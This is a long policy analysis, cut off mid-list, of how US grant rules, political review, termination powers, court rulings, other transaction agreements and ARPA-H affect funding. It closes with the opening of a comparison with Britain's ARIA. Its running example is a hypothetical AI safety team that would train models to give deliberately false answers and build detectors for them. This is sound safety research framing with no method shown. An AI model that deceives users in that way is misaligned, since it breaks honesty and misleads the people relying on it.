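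Peer review may continue, but only as advice. Appointees must use their own judgement and may not routinely accept what reviewers recommend. Awards must, where relevant, demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities. The order also bars grants from supporting certain things, including initiatives that "promote anti-American values", a phrase Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025) highlights. Some of its other instructions are less partisan, such as the one that agencies should spread awards over more recipients instead of returning to the same ones. This might help a small AI safety group that has never held a federal grant.

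The appointee's power varies by agency because the order is subject to each agency's statutes. NIH can fund a project only if its reviewers vote for it, so an appointee there can turn down a project the reviewers liked but cannot fund one they rejected. NSF has no such statutory requirement, so an appointee there could in principle push for a project as well as block one. At either agency, the appointee can also influence which research gets started by choosing the subjects of funding announcements.

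Before the order, NSF programme officers already needed a division director's agreement, but the director would usually discuss the proposal as a scientist. An appointee may know little about machine learning and can reject a proposal for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. In September 2026 the White House considered another order, which would have given appointees more control over NIH awards. The White House appeared to back away after members of both parties objected, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

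### How changed priorities became a ground for cancellation

The Congressional Research Service explains that the Uniform Guidance of 2013 let an agency end a grant on its own initiative only if the recipient had broken the award's terms. In August 2020, OMB also let agencies terminate an award, as far as the law allowed, if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The 2024 revision kept those words but tied them to the award's terms and conditions. A university could therefore check its grant agreement to see whether the agency had reserved this power.

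NSF has included the termination clause in its general grant conditions since at least November 2020, so the deception team would be accepting it along with the money. But the clause's legal basis is less secure than this suggests, because NSF has never amended the regulation that adopted the Uniform Guidance in December 2014. When a regulation cites a specific numbered rule, courts often read it as referring to the rule as it stood at the time. The Congressional Research Service points out that, on this reading, NSF's regulation would still incorporate the 2013 text, under which only a recipient's breach justified termination. NSF could answer that the university agreed to the newer clause when it took the award, and that agencies may generally set grant terms without making a regulation.

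The clause attracted little attention until 2025, when agencies used it and similar provisions to cancel awards in bulk. NIH and NSF each ended more than a thousand grants that year, many of them connected with diversity, gender or misinformation. In letters to universities in April 2025, NSF said it was ending grants because its priorities had changed, and that the decision was final and could not be appealed.

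Much of the later argument was about the words "no longer". On one reading, an award stops serving an agency's priorities when something about the project changes, for example when a laboratory loses the staff it needs. The government reads the words more broadly, so that an agency can also cancel an unchanged project because a new administration wants something else. Grant recipients rely much more on the first reading, since it would protect projects that are being carried out as promised.

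Executive Order 14332 tried to settle the matter for the future by directing OMB to require that discretionary grants allow *termination for convenience*, meaning the government can end an agreement it no longer wants even if the recipient is not at fault. It also told agencies to revise the terms of existing awards where the law allowed. Crowell & Moring concluded that the administration had effectively conceded that most grant agreements did not yet give it this power. OMB's position is that the 2020 wording already did and only needs clarifying. Neither claim can be right for every award, because the terms differed from agency to agency. But the order to add this power to existing agreements is evidence against OMB's position.

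### Which court can hear a challenge

A university that loses a grant might sue in either of two courts. A federal district court can set aside unlawful agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act, which could restore the grant before the research team disbands. The Court of Federal Claims hears claims for money under contracts with the government. It can generally award damages but cannot order an agency to restore a research programme.

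Several states challenged the Department of Education's cancellation of teacher-training grants, and a district judge temporarily ordered the department to keep the money available. On 4 April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. The majority thought the judge was probably enforcing a contractual obligation to pay money, which is a matter for the Court of Federal Claims. The Court did not decide whether the department had cancelled the grants lawfully.

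The Supreme Court ruled in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* on 21 August 2025. A district judge in Massachusetts had found NIH's grant terminations unlawful and set aside both the terminations and the internal guidance behind them. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the part of the judgment that restored the grants, and a different five-to-four majority left in place the part that struck down the guidance. Only Justice Barrett agreed with both results. She reasoned that a challenge to a general policy belongs in a district court, while a challenge to the loss of a particular grant belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. Chief Justice Roberts replied that a court able to strike down the guidance could also undo the terminations that resulted from it.

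Both rulings came on emergency requests and did not finally decide the merits, but lower courts have had to follow them. A university can now persuade one court that a policy was unlawful and still need a second lawsuit, in the Court of Federal Claims, to recover money for its grant. Judges of that court have disagreed about whether a research grant is a contract they can enforce. The agency makes the award to the university, so the scientist who leads the project is not a party to it and may have no contract claim if the university chooses not to sue.

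Constitutional claims have been more successful. In *Trump v. Thakur*, University of California researchers challenged grant terminations made under two January 2025 orders against diversity programmes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a preliminary injunction for one group of them because the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing a viewpoint. It held that grantees without a free speech claim had to go to the Court of Federal Claims. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026), but that refusal sets no national precedent.

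A Fourth Circuit panel, however, vacated an injunction against the same two orders in 2026. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, has heard argument on a ruling that stopped the government from cutting Harvard's funding over the university's protected speech. Legal 500 advises recipients to keep termination notices and correspondence, because the agency's stated reason may determine which court can hear the claim.

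In another Massachusetts case, a district judge ruled that the administration cannot terminate grants it has already awarded solely because of the President's current priorities. On 3 November 2026 she refused to suspend her judgment and criticised the government for deliberately slowing the case, according to *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling* (Manganis, 2026). A month later a First Circuit panel also refused, finding no proof that the judgment would cause the government irreparable harm during its appeal, according to *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (Ferrarin, 2026). The First Circuit could still reverse the judgment.

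If NSF cancelled the deception project, the university's chances in court would depend heavily on the reasons NSF gave in its termination letter. An objection to the team's published opinions would support a free speech claim in a district court. If NSF wrote that it now preferred to fund robotics, the university would probably have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, unless it could rely on the Massachusetts judgment.

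### What OMB proposed in May 2026

The Office of Management and Budget's proposed *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), published on 29 May, would write much of the 2025 order into the government-wide grant rules and remove the ambiguity about whose priorities count. It would rewrite section 200.340 so that an agency could end an award when termination is in the agency's interest. That includes cases where the award fails to serve the programme's aims, the agency's priorities or the national interest, judged "as they exist at the time of the termination". The rewrite drops the words "no longer", so an agency would not have to show that the project had ever fitted its priorities, or that anything about the project had changed.

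Nearly all discretionary awards would have to include this clause. The exceptions are money that a statute entitles the recipient to, such as formula grants, and some named programmes, including semiconductor awards under the CHIPS Act. An agency would need OMB's approval to exempt another class of awards, such as long-term safety research, unless a statute already required the exemption.

The agency would have to explain its decision, but only briefly. Citing the clause would not be enough, but a short explanation that another project would serve the programme better could be. In its notice, the agency would tell the university to stop work and invite a short statement about the costs of stopping. The university would have no right to a hearing inside the agency unless another law provided one, though the agency could still choose to hear it. OMB describes this as existing policy, since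 the current Guidance requires hearings only for alleged non-compliance. OMB also argues that a recipient is badly placed to give evidence about an agency's priorities. A cancellation for changed priorities would not appear in the federal database of terminations for misconduct, so it should not harm the university's next application.

A new suspension power would let an agency order work to stop temporarily without alleging a breach. OMB modelled it on a procurement rule under which a stop-work order lasts 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. A 90-day stop might make the deception team miss a conference deadline or lose access to a model that its developer was about to withdraw.

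Section 200.205, on merit review, would require senior appointees to check awards before an agency issues them, and would describe peer review as advisory. OMB would also state expressly that, where a programme's statute permits, a funding notice may provide for open competition, limited competition or selection without competition. This might make it easier for a programme officer with a sympathetic appointee to fund a chosen laboratory directly. If the appointee were unsympathetic, even an excellent open competition could end without an award, because the rule would also confirm that publishing a notice does not oblige the agency to fund anyone.

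Some of the smaller changes would affect the research more often than a cancellation would. Grantees could charge publication costs only if a statute required publication or the agency approved them in advance. Conference attendance would need approval in the award's terms. A ban on using federal money for certain foreign collaborations could stop American and Chinese researchers from using a grant to work together on AI safety, if China counted as a covered country and no exception applied.

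Once agencies had adopted the new regulation, the proposal would also let OMB bind universities, as well as agencies, to later amendments on a date OMB chose. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 statute that allows it to set financial management requirements and give direction "to the executive branch". The Congressional Research Service observes that the statute does not expressly let OMB bind anyone outside the executive branch, and that no federal court appears to have ruled on the point.

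### The arguments for and against

OMB argues that agencies misused their discretion between 2021 and 2024 and that elected leaders need stronger means of correcting them. Its main example from science is a 2024 report by Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. The staff classified 27 per cent of that year's new NSF grants as promoting diversity initiatives or other left-wing perspectives, compared with 0.29 per cent in 2021. These figures depend on how the staff classified the grants. Even if the classification is right, the problem is which projects agencies chose, and stricter selection could address that without a power to cancel grants. OMB considered that alternative and replied that circumstances and priorities can also change after an award begins.

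In its other argument, OMB compares grants to procurement contracts, which the government has long been able to end for convenience. OMB sees no reason why the government should have to keep paying for a grant that it would drop if it were a contract. The comparison works best when an agency has learned something new, for example that another laboratory has already solved the problem. It works less well for the recipient, because grants normally reimburse only costs. A company can include some compensation for risk in its price and may recover a profit on completed work when the government cancels, but a university cannot charge extra for the risk that its project will end early.

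Critics say the grounds for termination are too broad. The U.S. Conference of Mayors warned that appointees could end assistance partway through on vaguely defined grounds such as "reputational harm". That phrase corresponds to a part of the rule about organisations that receive federal money through another recipient, such as a small laboratory working under a university's grant. Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* recounts that Senate Democrats argued in a letter of 1 July 2026 that OMB had exceeded its statutory authority and that broad termination powers would weaken Congress's control of spending. OMB answers that a power to choose recipients includes a power to reconsider the choice, if the award gives clear notice and no statute forbids it.

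That answer is plausible for programmes in which Congress has said almost nothing about how to choose projects, but weaker where Congress has prescribed the procedure. If NIH needs the support of a majority of reviewers before it can fund a project, an official who later cancels the project on policy grounds may be undoing part of what Congress wanted the reviewers to protect. The peer review statute does not expressly forbid this, so the university would have to persuade a court to infer a prohibition.

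### What Congress blocked and what agencies did anyway

Section 157 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, blocks the rule through 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the act 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). These margins overstate support for the block, because the act also kept the government open.

The block delays the rule but does not cancel it. An expert on regulation told AIP, the American Institute of Physics, that OMB staff could probably continue answering the almost 165,000 comments received and drafting the final text. AIP also noted that OMB's director, Russell Vought, had said the office would not implement the rule until 1 January 2027. In mid-November, Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026) described renewal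 of the block as still undecided. In the autumn, senior senators had discussed writing protections for research grants into the annual spending bills, but the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warned before the deadline that none of the proposed funding bills would block the rule. Without a renewal, OMB could finalise the rule from 12 December.

Some agencies have meanwhile tried to adopt similar rules themselves. More than 100 organisations complained to Congress on 5 November 2026 that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules mirroring OMB's. NASA and the Departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development had sought to put parts of the proposal into their grant policies, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). The coalition sees this as a way round the act. Section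 157 covers a "substantially similar" rule, but an agency could argue that a rule about its own grants does not revise the government-wide Guidance. Agencies can also act quickly, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally exempts grant rules from the requirement to invite public comment.

The table shows which powers were in force in early December 2026 and what OMB's rule would change.

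| | In force | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Political review | Senior appointees review funding notices and awards under the 2025 order | The same review as part of the government-wide grant rules |
| Peer review | Advisory under the order, but a favourable vote remains a legal condition at NIH | Advisory in the government-wide rules, still subject to statutes such as NIH's |
| Cancellation for changed priorities | Possible if the award's terms allow it and no statute or court order prevents it | A required clause in nearly all discretionary awards, judged by priorities on the day of termination |
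| Temporary stop to work | Government-wide rules provide for it when a recipient breaks the terms | Available without any breach |
| Hearing inside the agency | Required for alleged non-compliance, not for changed priorities | The same |
| New OMB requirements | Agencies apply them to recipients | They bind recipients directly on OMB's chosen date |

### What this means for a three-year project

Suppose the deception team asks for three years instead of two. It would train models to give false answers in the first year, build detectors in the second, and test the detectors on other laboratories' models in the third. An award starting in early 2027 would run into 2030, past the January 2029 presidential inauguration. The project would therefore have to fit the priorities of two administrations, or at least go unnoticed by one of them.

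If NSF cancelled after 18 months, the university could normally charge the costs it had properly incurred up to that date, as well as any computing commitment it had made in good faith and could not cancel. It could not count on money for the next year of a doctoral student's stipend. The larger loss would be scientific, because nobody would have tested the team's detectors on unfamiliar models, so the team would not know whether they work.

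Small annual risks also add up. A project with a 5 per cent chance of cancellation each year would have about a 14 per cent chance of being cancelled within three years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would be 27 per cent. These rates are only illustrative. The terminations of 2025 fell mostly on other subjects, so nobody can use them to reliably estimate the risk for AI safety grants.

The administration's stated interests give the team some protection. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on making AI systems interpretable, controllable and robust, and a detector for deceptive models fits those goals well. Research on misinformation would be at greater risk. In April 2025 NSF announced that it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation in ways that could infringe protected speech, and OMB's proposal lists AI-powered social media censorship tools among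 its examples of wasteful spending. A team studying whether a model misleads its users might therefore describe the work as reliability or security research, and leave out political falsehoods, which it would otherwise have studied.

The power to stop projects can also support bold funding, because an official may be more willing to fund an odd idea if the agency can withdraw when it fails. ARPA could stop paying its laboratories in 1963. The effect depends on who makes the decision and why. A programme manager who ends a detector project because the detectors do not work frees money for a better approach. If an appointee ends it because the subject has gone out of favour, researchers learn to avoid long projects on other subjects that might be dropped for the same reason. Under a grant, the team could reduce the damage by publishing its training data and first results in the first year,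 though this would leave less time for the harder tests. An agency with authority to use an other transaction agreement could instead negotiate different termination terms from the start.

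## What do other transaction agreements free a US agency from?

An other transaction agreement could protect the deception team against cancellation better than an NSF grant, because the agency and the university would write the termination clause themselves. They would also settle the payment schedule, the accounting rules and who owns any invention. An agency can offer such an agreement only if Congress has authorised it to. The Defense Department has this authority and commits more than $18 billion a year through such agreements, mostly to prototypes. Many civilian agencies lack it or have it only for certain programmes.

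### How the power works

Most rules on federal money apply to a named type of agreement. The Competition in Contracting Act covers procurement contracts, and the Uniform Guidance covers grants and cooperative agreements. The U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* defines other transactions as "transactions, other than procurement contracts, grants, and cooperative agreements", and the Defense Department's statute uses similar words. Other transactions are therefore exempt from the rules written for those three types, and Congress does not have to exempt them from each rule separately. They are still subject to rules that cover anyone dealing with the government, such as criminal penalties for lying to an official.

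Congress first used the phrase "other transactions" in NASA's founding statute of 1958. *Other Transactions (OTs) Overview* (2026), a briefing by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, dates NIH's first authority to use them to 1972 and DARPA's to 1989. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* show that DARPA's authority began as a trial due to expire in September 1991, and that Congress then made it permanent and extended it to the military departments. Congress extended the authority to prototypes in the 1990s, and in 2001 it allowed the Defense Department to move from prototypes to production.

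The Defense Department uses these agreements mainly to attract companies that avoid government work. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) lists the companies' usual complaints, which are that they might lose intellectual property, that awards take too long, and that a standard contract may require an accounting system no private customer would ask for. An other transaction lets both sides negotiate terms from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Universities have less to gain, since they already have offices that handle federal grants.

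### A research agreement or a prototype agreement?

Two sections of Title 10 let the Defense Department make other transaction agreements. Section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research, and section 4022 covers prototypes. The deception study fits section 4021 if its purpose is to learn how false answers arise inside a model, but section 4022 fits better if the department wants a working detector.

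Section 4021 contains no competition requirement. Its confidentiality clause protects proposals submitted in a "competitive or noncompetitive process", so Congress evidently expected some awards to be made without competition. The statute that requires the department to hold competitions for university research refers to grants and contracts, and its wording does not appear to cover other transactions. A defence official could therefore in principle fund the deception team without inviting competing proposals, which the department's grant rules forbid. The department's policies could still require a competition.

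The section does cap the government's contribution at what the other parties provide, where the Secretary of Defense finds that practicable. If the deception study cost $600,000, the department would pay at most $300,000, and the university would have to find the rest or persuade the department that a match was impracticable. The research must also, as far as practicable, not duplicate the department's existing work. The section also linked these agreements to projects for which a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement was not feasible or appropriate, until Congress removed that test in December 2021. Congress had already told the Secretary in 2017 to prefer other transactions in science and technology programmes where appropriate.

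A prototype agreement has a narrower purpose. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires the project to be directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective or to improving equipment that the armed forces use or may acquire. But a prototype can be a proof of concept, a model, a process or a new defence use for commercial technology, so software that flags false answers could qualify. DARPA uses prototype agreements for some small, fast AI awards.

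The project must also meet one of four conditions:

- A non-profit research institution or a "nontraditional defense contractor" takes a significant part. The second term roughly means a firm that has not recently held a defence contract under the full government accounting standards.
- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
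- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A university laboratory would probably count as a non-profit research institution, so its participation alone should be enough. The team would then need no matching money, because section 4022 waives the matching rule in section 4021. But the department would have to use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable". This less strict standard, which also applies to small purchases, could sometimes allow an official to approach only one laboratory.

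If the department chose the team competitively and the prototype succeeded, it could order the finished detector without a second competition. The original notice would not have to mention that possibility, because Congress dropped the requirement in 2022.

The defence authorisation Act for fiscal 2026 made almost no change to the statutory section on prototype projects. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of that section updated in September 2026, lists only a corrected spelling of "Under Secretary". The same Act created a separate power to use other transactions for military construction and repairs, according to Burkhart, Koger and Wakefield (2026), in *Other Transaction Authority May Change Military Construction*.

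### What falls away and what stays

Other transaction agreements are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation and the Competition in Contracting Act. According to ARPA-H, they are also exempt from the law that makes contractors disclose certified cost data, the government's Cost Accounting Standards, and the Contract Disputes Act, which sets out how a contractor pursues a claim. The agency and the research team can agree on their own terms instead. For example, they might agree that the government will pay $50,000 when the team releases a set of deceptive models and will not inspect the payroll for that work.

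Other transactions are also exempt from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies keep inventions they make with federal money but gives the government a licence and, in some circumstances, the power to make the owner license others. Without it, a company could negotiate to keep more control, or the government could insist on wider rights to a safety tool it wants others to use. ARPA-H warns that intellectual property will probably be the most complicated and time-consuming part of the negotiation. A university with a standard grant can avoid much of that negotiation.

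A research agreement has two smaller advantages. The department may pay in advance, which would help a non-profit that doesn't have the cash to hire staff before being reimbursed. It can also keep proposals and confidential technical information from public release for five years, so an AI company might be more willing to describe an unreleased model in its application.

Appropriations law still applies, including the Antideficiency Act, and the agency must spend its money on a need that arises while the money is available. The False Claims Act, the ban on false statements, the government's list of excluded organisations, and civil rights and environmental laws also apply. At ARPA-H, so do the rules on research misconduct and human subjects. If the deception team asked patients to judge a medical chatbot's answers, it would need the usual ethics review.

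The criminal conflict-of-interest statute that bound Licklider's generation applies to every type of agreement. Congress also made the procurement ethics rules apply to prototype agreements as if they were ordinary purchases.

Large prototype agreements need high-level approval. Above $100 million, the head of the contracting activity must find in writing that the project meets the entry conditions and that the agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a senior procurement executive must find the agreement essential to critical national security objectives, and the department must notify Congress 30 days beforehand. At DARPA, the director makes both findings. In December 2024, Congress lowered the rank of the approving officials elsewhere in the department. A $300,000 study would fall below both thresholds.

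The study would also be too small for the main audit clause, which covers prototype agreements worth more than $5 million. These agreements must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the participants' records for up to three years after the final payment. The clause does not apply to a participant that gave no government body audit access in the previous year, so a start-up new to federal work could receive a large award without giving GAO access to its records. The department can also waive the clause in the public interest if it tells Congress and GAO why before it signs.

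### Which civilian agencies have the power

Civilian agencies' power to use other transaction agreements varies widely. Collins (2026) reports in *MITRE Calls for Reform of OT Rules to Accelerate Pentagon's Acquisition* that, according to the non-profit research organisation MITRE, NASA, the Commerce Department and the Federal Aviation Administration can use these agreements without the Defense Department's restriction to research and prototypes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, but an office does not automatically have its department's power.

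Other agencies can use other transactions for particular work. The U.S. Code's *Research projects; transactions other than contracts and grants* lets the Coast Guard use them for basic, applied and advanced research and join some defence prototype projects. BARDA, the health department's office for developing vaccines and drugs for emergencies, got this power in 2006. According to ARPA-H, the energy research agency ARPA-E got it in 2011. NIH can use other transactions for some programmes but not for its ordinary research grants.

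NSF's authority to use other transactions matters most to the deception team. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 lets NSF use them for its technology directorate, which helps turn research into products and services. The computer science programmes that would normally fund the study are outside that directorate, so their officers could not offer the team such an agreement under that Act. They might persuade the technology directorate to take on the detector instead.

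### ARPA-H

Congress set up ARPA-H in 2022 to fund medical research that NIH might consider too risky. Sekar and Gallo (2022), in *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)*, explain that the Biden administration modelled it on DARPA, with programme managers who serve limited terms, choose projects themselves and pay as milestones are met. They cite some evidence that NIH's reliance on consensus among reviewers makes it less likely to fund research that might transform a field. Congress provided the first $1 billion in March 2022 and passed a permanent statute that December.

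ARPA-H is legally part of NIH, but its director reports to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* bars ARPA-H from being located on NIH's campuses. It also prohibits the director from hiring anyone who has worked at NIH in the past three years, unless that person is uniquely qualified.

The most important exemption covers all research that ARPA-H funds, whether by grant, contract or other transaction, so it does not depend on the power to use other transactions. Congress excused this research from NIH's peer review requirement and from review by an advisory council. An ARPA-H programme manager therefore does not need the two favourable votes that an NIH project needs.

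The health department added a wider exemption in March 2023. HHS's *Exemption of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) From Policies* (2023) frees the agency from every NIH policy in force on 28 December 2022, on the ground that it needs its own culture and way of doing business. But ARPA-H must still follow the department's policies and submit all major policy, programme and operational decisions to the Secretary. If it needs a policy it has not yet written, it must use NIH's until it writes its own. A new agency has many such gaps, so this condition could bring back some NIH rules in its early years.

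Suppose an ARPA-H programme manager wants to know whether medical chatbots hide their uncertainty from patients, and thinks the deception team could find out. The manager first sets public goals and milestones for the programme in consultation with the director. A funding announcement follows. Under the U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency–Health*, the manager then chooses projects on merit, considering their novelty, the applicants' ability and the chance of transforming medicine. The manager may ask outsiders for advice but does not need their votes.

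To use an other transaction, the manager must then send the director a request explaining why the agreement is essential to the project's success. The director must approve each use, and the manager must report to the director for every year the agreement runs. A grant or cooperative agreement does not need this request. ARPA-H's model letter for a cooperative agreement places the award under ordinary grant law. An other transaction therefore involves fewer outside rules but more internal paperwork, so a busy manager might choose a cooperative agreement for a small university project.

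After the award, the manager must review the project within 18 months and before releasing more money. The director can restructure or end a project that is not achieving its goals. The statute also bars awards to an organisation that already has more than three active ones, which might exclude a large medical school with several ARPA-H projects.

At ARPA-H, as with Project MAC, one technically trained manager picks the project and a director approves it. But the ARPA-H manager must also publish an announcement and apply written criteria.

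| | Defense research agreement | Defense prototype agreement | ARPA-H other transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic, applied or advanced research | A prototype directly relevant to defence personnel or equipment | Research serving ARPA-H's health goals |
| Competition | Section 4021 does not require it | To the maximum extent practicable | To the maximum extent practicable |
| Money from other sources | At least half, where practicable | One-third, unless the project meets another entry condition | The awards provision sets no share |
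| Special approval | Section 4021 sets no financial threshold | Written findings above $100 million | The director approves every use |
| GAO access to records | Section 4021 requires no clause | Normally required above $5 million | The awards provision requires no clause |

### Where the money goes

According to GAO, the Defense Department committed $1.8 billion to prototype and production agreements in fiscal 2016, nearly $17 billion in 2021 and just over $18 billion in 2024. GAO adjusted the comparison between 2021 and 2024 for inflation. The rise was uneven, as GAO's figures for 2022 add up to only about $12 billion and the 2021 total included $3.4 billion for developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Prototypes made up 90 per cent of the $62.9 billion committed from 2021 to 2024.

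The totals show that the department can run a very large programme outside procurement law. GAO left research agreements out of these figures, so they give little indication of how often the department uses the agreement that would best suit the deception study. Since 2014 the department has not had to send Congress an annual report on research agreements, which had to explain why a contract or grant was unsuitable in each case. In 1963 an ARPA official who relied on the procurement law's research exception faced more reporting to Congress.

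The Trump administration has tried to increase the use of other transactions. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them a default choice for certain software projects, and in April an executive order told the Defense Department to prefer them more generally. In December, however, *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), by the market research service GovWin IQ, found no real increase in spending on, or use of, the department's non-traditional purchasing powers. GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) also reported that spending "remains steady".

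Ten organisations received 57 per cent of the money that GAO counted. Four of them, the large established defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, together received $8.2 billion, or 13 per cent of the total. Microsoft and AstraZeneca were also among the ten, and both count as nontraditional contractors, a label that covers some of the world's largest companies as well as start-ups.

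The other four managed consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and non-profits that work in one area of technology. The department makes an agreement with the manager, who sends requests for proposals to the members and passes most of the money on to them. The four managers received $24.5 billion, so the top-ten figure exaggerates how much a few organisations kept. The department lacks complete data on how much nontraditional contractors receive, so it is hard to say who ended up with the money. In December 2024 Congress gave the department a year to set up a process for tracking awards to nontraditional contractors and small businesses, including awards made through consortia.

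Consortia handled half of all prototype spending. Joining one could help the deception team find a defence customer, because the department sends some requests only to consortia, and outside laboratories might never hear about them. Consortia are more open than Licklider's circle of friends, since organisations can apply to join, but a competition among members is still narrower than a public call.

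GAO also found that the department does not know how often prototypes lead to products. It tracks production under other transactions, which came to $2 billion in 2024, but not the standard contracts that follow successful prototypes. This gap matters because the department planned to switch to standard contracts to produce ten of the 18 weapon systems in GAO's sample. Officials told GAO that standard contracts gave them a better view of costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to track these contracts.

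One of the best-known agreements was the Army's ten-year production agreement with Microsoft, worth up to $21.9 billion, for an augmented-reality headset based on a commercial product. Hardware and software problems delayed the headset, and the Army cut the programme back and planned a new competition. The type of agreement may not have been at fault, since a standard contract might have run into the same technical problems. But the case shows that exemption from procurement rules offers little protection against choosing an immature product.

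### Can a rejected competitor object?

GAO treats other transaction awards much as it treats grants, and normally reviews only timely protests that the agency should have used a procurement contract. In 2018 GAO upheld Oracle's protest against an Army production agreement for cloud services because the original prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and the prototype was not finished. Congress has since relaxed the rules on notice, but the prototype must still succeed before an agency can award follow-on production without competition.

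The Court of Federal Claims can hear objections connected with a procurement, but its judges have disagreed about when an other transaction has that connection. In 2019 the court refused to hear SpaceX's challenge to Air Force agreements for developing rockets because it considered them separate from the later purchase of launches. Blank Rome's *Claims Court Breathes Life into Another Path to Protest OTAs* (2025) describes how hard it has been for unsuccessful bidders to find a tribunal that would hear them.

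In February 2025 Judge Armando Bonilla of the same court took a broader view of its jurisdiction in *Raytheon Company v. United States*. Raytheon objected when the Missile Defense Agency chose Northrop Grumman to develop an interceptor under an agreement worth about $650 million. Bloomberg Government's *Raytheon Can Challenge Northrop's 'Other Transaction' Selection* (2025) reports that the government argued the court had no jurisdiction because the award did not involve a procurement. Bonilla disagreed. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court of Federal Claims Announces Itself as the "De Facto Forum"* (2025), he wanted a predictable rule to replace years of conflicting decisions that depended on the facts of each case.

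Although the court agreed in February to hear Raytheon's protest, Bloomberg Law's *Northrop Grumman, US Defeat Raytheon’s Missile System Protest* (2025) reports that the court ruled for the government and Northrop Grumman in June. Crowell & Moring's *CFC Rejects Government’s “Narrow and Oversimplistic View” of Tucker Act Jurisdiction* (2025) places the February decision in a growing line of cases that accept jurisdiction, though one judge's ruling does not bind the court's other judges.

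A rival laboratory would probably find the deception study harder to challenge than Raytheon found the interceptor award, because the missile agency wanted a weapon it might later buy, while a research agreement might end with a published paper. An agreement for a detector prototype with a production option would be easier to challenge. Even then, a lawsuit would not automatically stop the work.

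### Does this restore the freedom of the 1960s?

For research agreements, Section 4021 lets the defence department support basic research without a mandatory competition, pay in advance and negotiate almost every term. It covers companies as well as universities, so it is broader than the university exception of 1947. An official with this power could lawfully repeat much of what Licklider did with Fano, without pretending that the resulting proposal was unsolicited.

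Agencies often give up some of the freedom that other transaction agreements allow. ARPA-H tells its teams not to mimic the procurement regulations, and warns that agencies may add policies and layers of approval that defeat the agreements' purpose. Contracting officers copy familiar clauses because they know how auditors and lawyers will read them, and may have to defend a new clause alone. MITRE also says an outdated Defense Department regulation describes prototype agreements more narrowly than the statute does, and wants it repealed because a rejected competitor could use the mismatch to challenge an award.

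ARPA-H says that other transaction agreements do not guarantee a faster award than a contract, grant or cooperative agreement, and that academic institutions may have little experience with them. For a $300,000 university study, a month of bargaining over patents and accounting could outweigh the benefit of the flexibility. An EAGER grant would give the team standard terms that its university already understands.

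Political control may also continue when an agency uses an other transaction instead of a grant. The 2025 order on grant review applies to discretionary grants, so it may not cover other transactions, but an agency head can impose the same review as a matter of policy. At ARPA-H, major decisions already go to the Secretary, a political appointee. A negotiated termination clause would offer firmer protection if the agency's lawyers agreed to limit the government's right to end the agreement.

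The agreement would be most useful for a project that needs a company's cooperation. Suppose the deception team wanted to test its detectors on a leading AI developer's unreleased model. The developer might refuse a standard contract because of the accounting rules, or because it feared that the government would claim rights in its software. Under a research agreement, the department could claim no rights in the developer's existing technology, protect its confidential information and perhaps count the developer's computing time towards the matching share. The university could negotiate the right to publish its results, including unfavourable ones. A grant to the university alone could pay for the researchers, but it could not require the developer to give them access to the model.

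## What did Britain exempt ARIA from, and what still binds it?

An other transaction agreement frees an American agency from the rules written for other types of agreement. When Parliament created ARIA, the British counterpart of ARPA, in 2022, it instead exempted the agency itself from certain laws, whatever type of agreement it signs. ARIA can give a grant, sign a research contract or buy shares in a start-up without running a public tender. But its money comes from a government department, with many of the usual conditions attached.

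Suppose a British university laboratory wants £300,000 for a study like the American deception project. An official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which sponsors ARIA, would prefer to fund it without a competition. Comparing that official's options with ARIA's shows how much ARIA's exemptions matter.

### The rules for other British funders

The official would have little trouble finding a legal power, since the Science and Technology Act 1965 lets the Secretary of State, the minister who heads the department, fund research by others. No general statute requires a competition for every grant. Most of the limits come from Treasury and Cabinet Office documents, which departments follow even though Parliament has not enacted them.

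The most important is the Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money*. It makes one senior person in each public body, the *accounting officer*, personally answerable to Parliament for the body's spending. In DSIT this is the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The accounting officer applies four tests:

- Regularity: is the spending lawful and within what Parliament has authorised?
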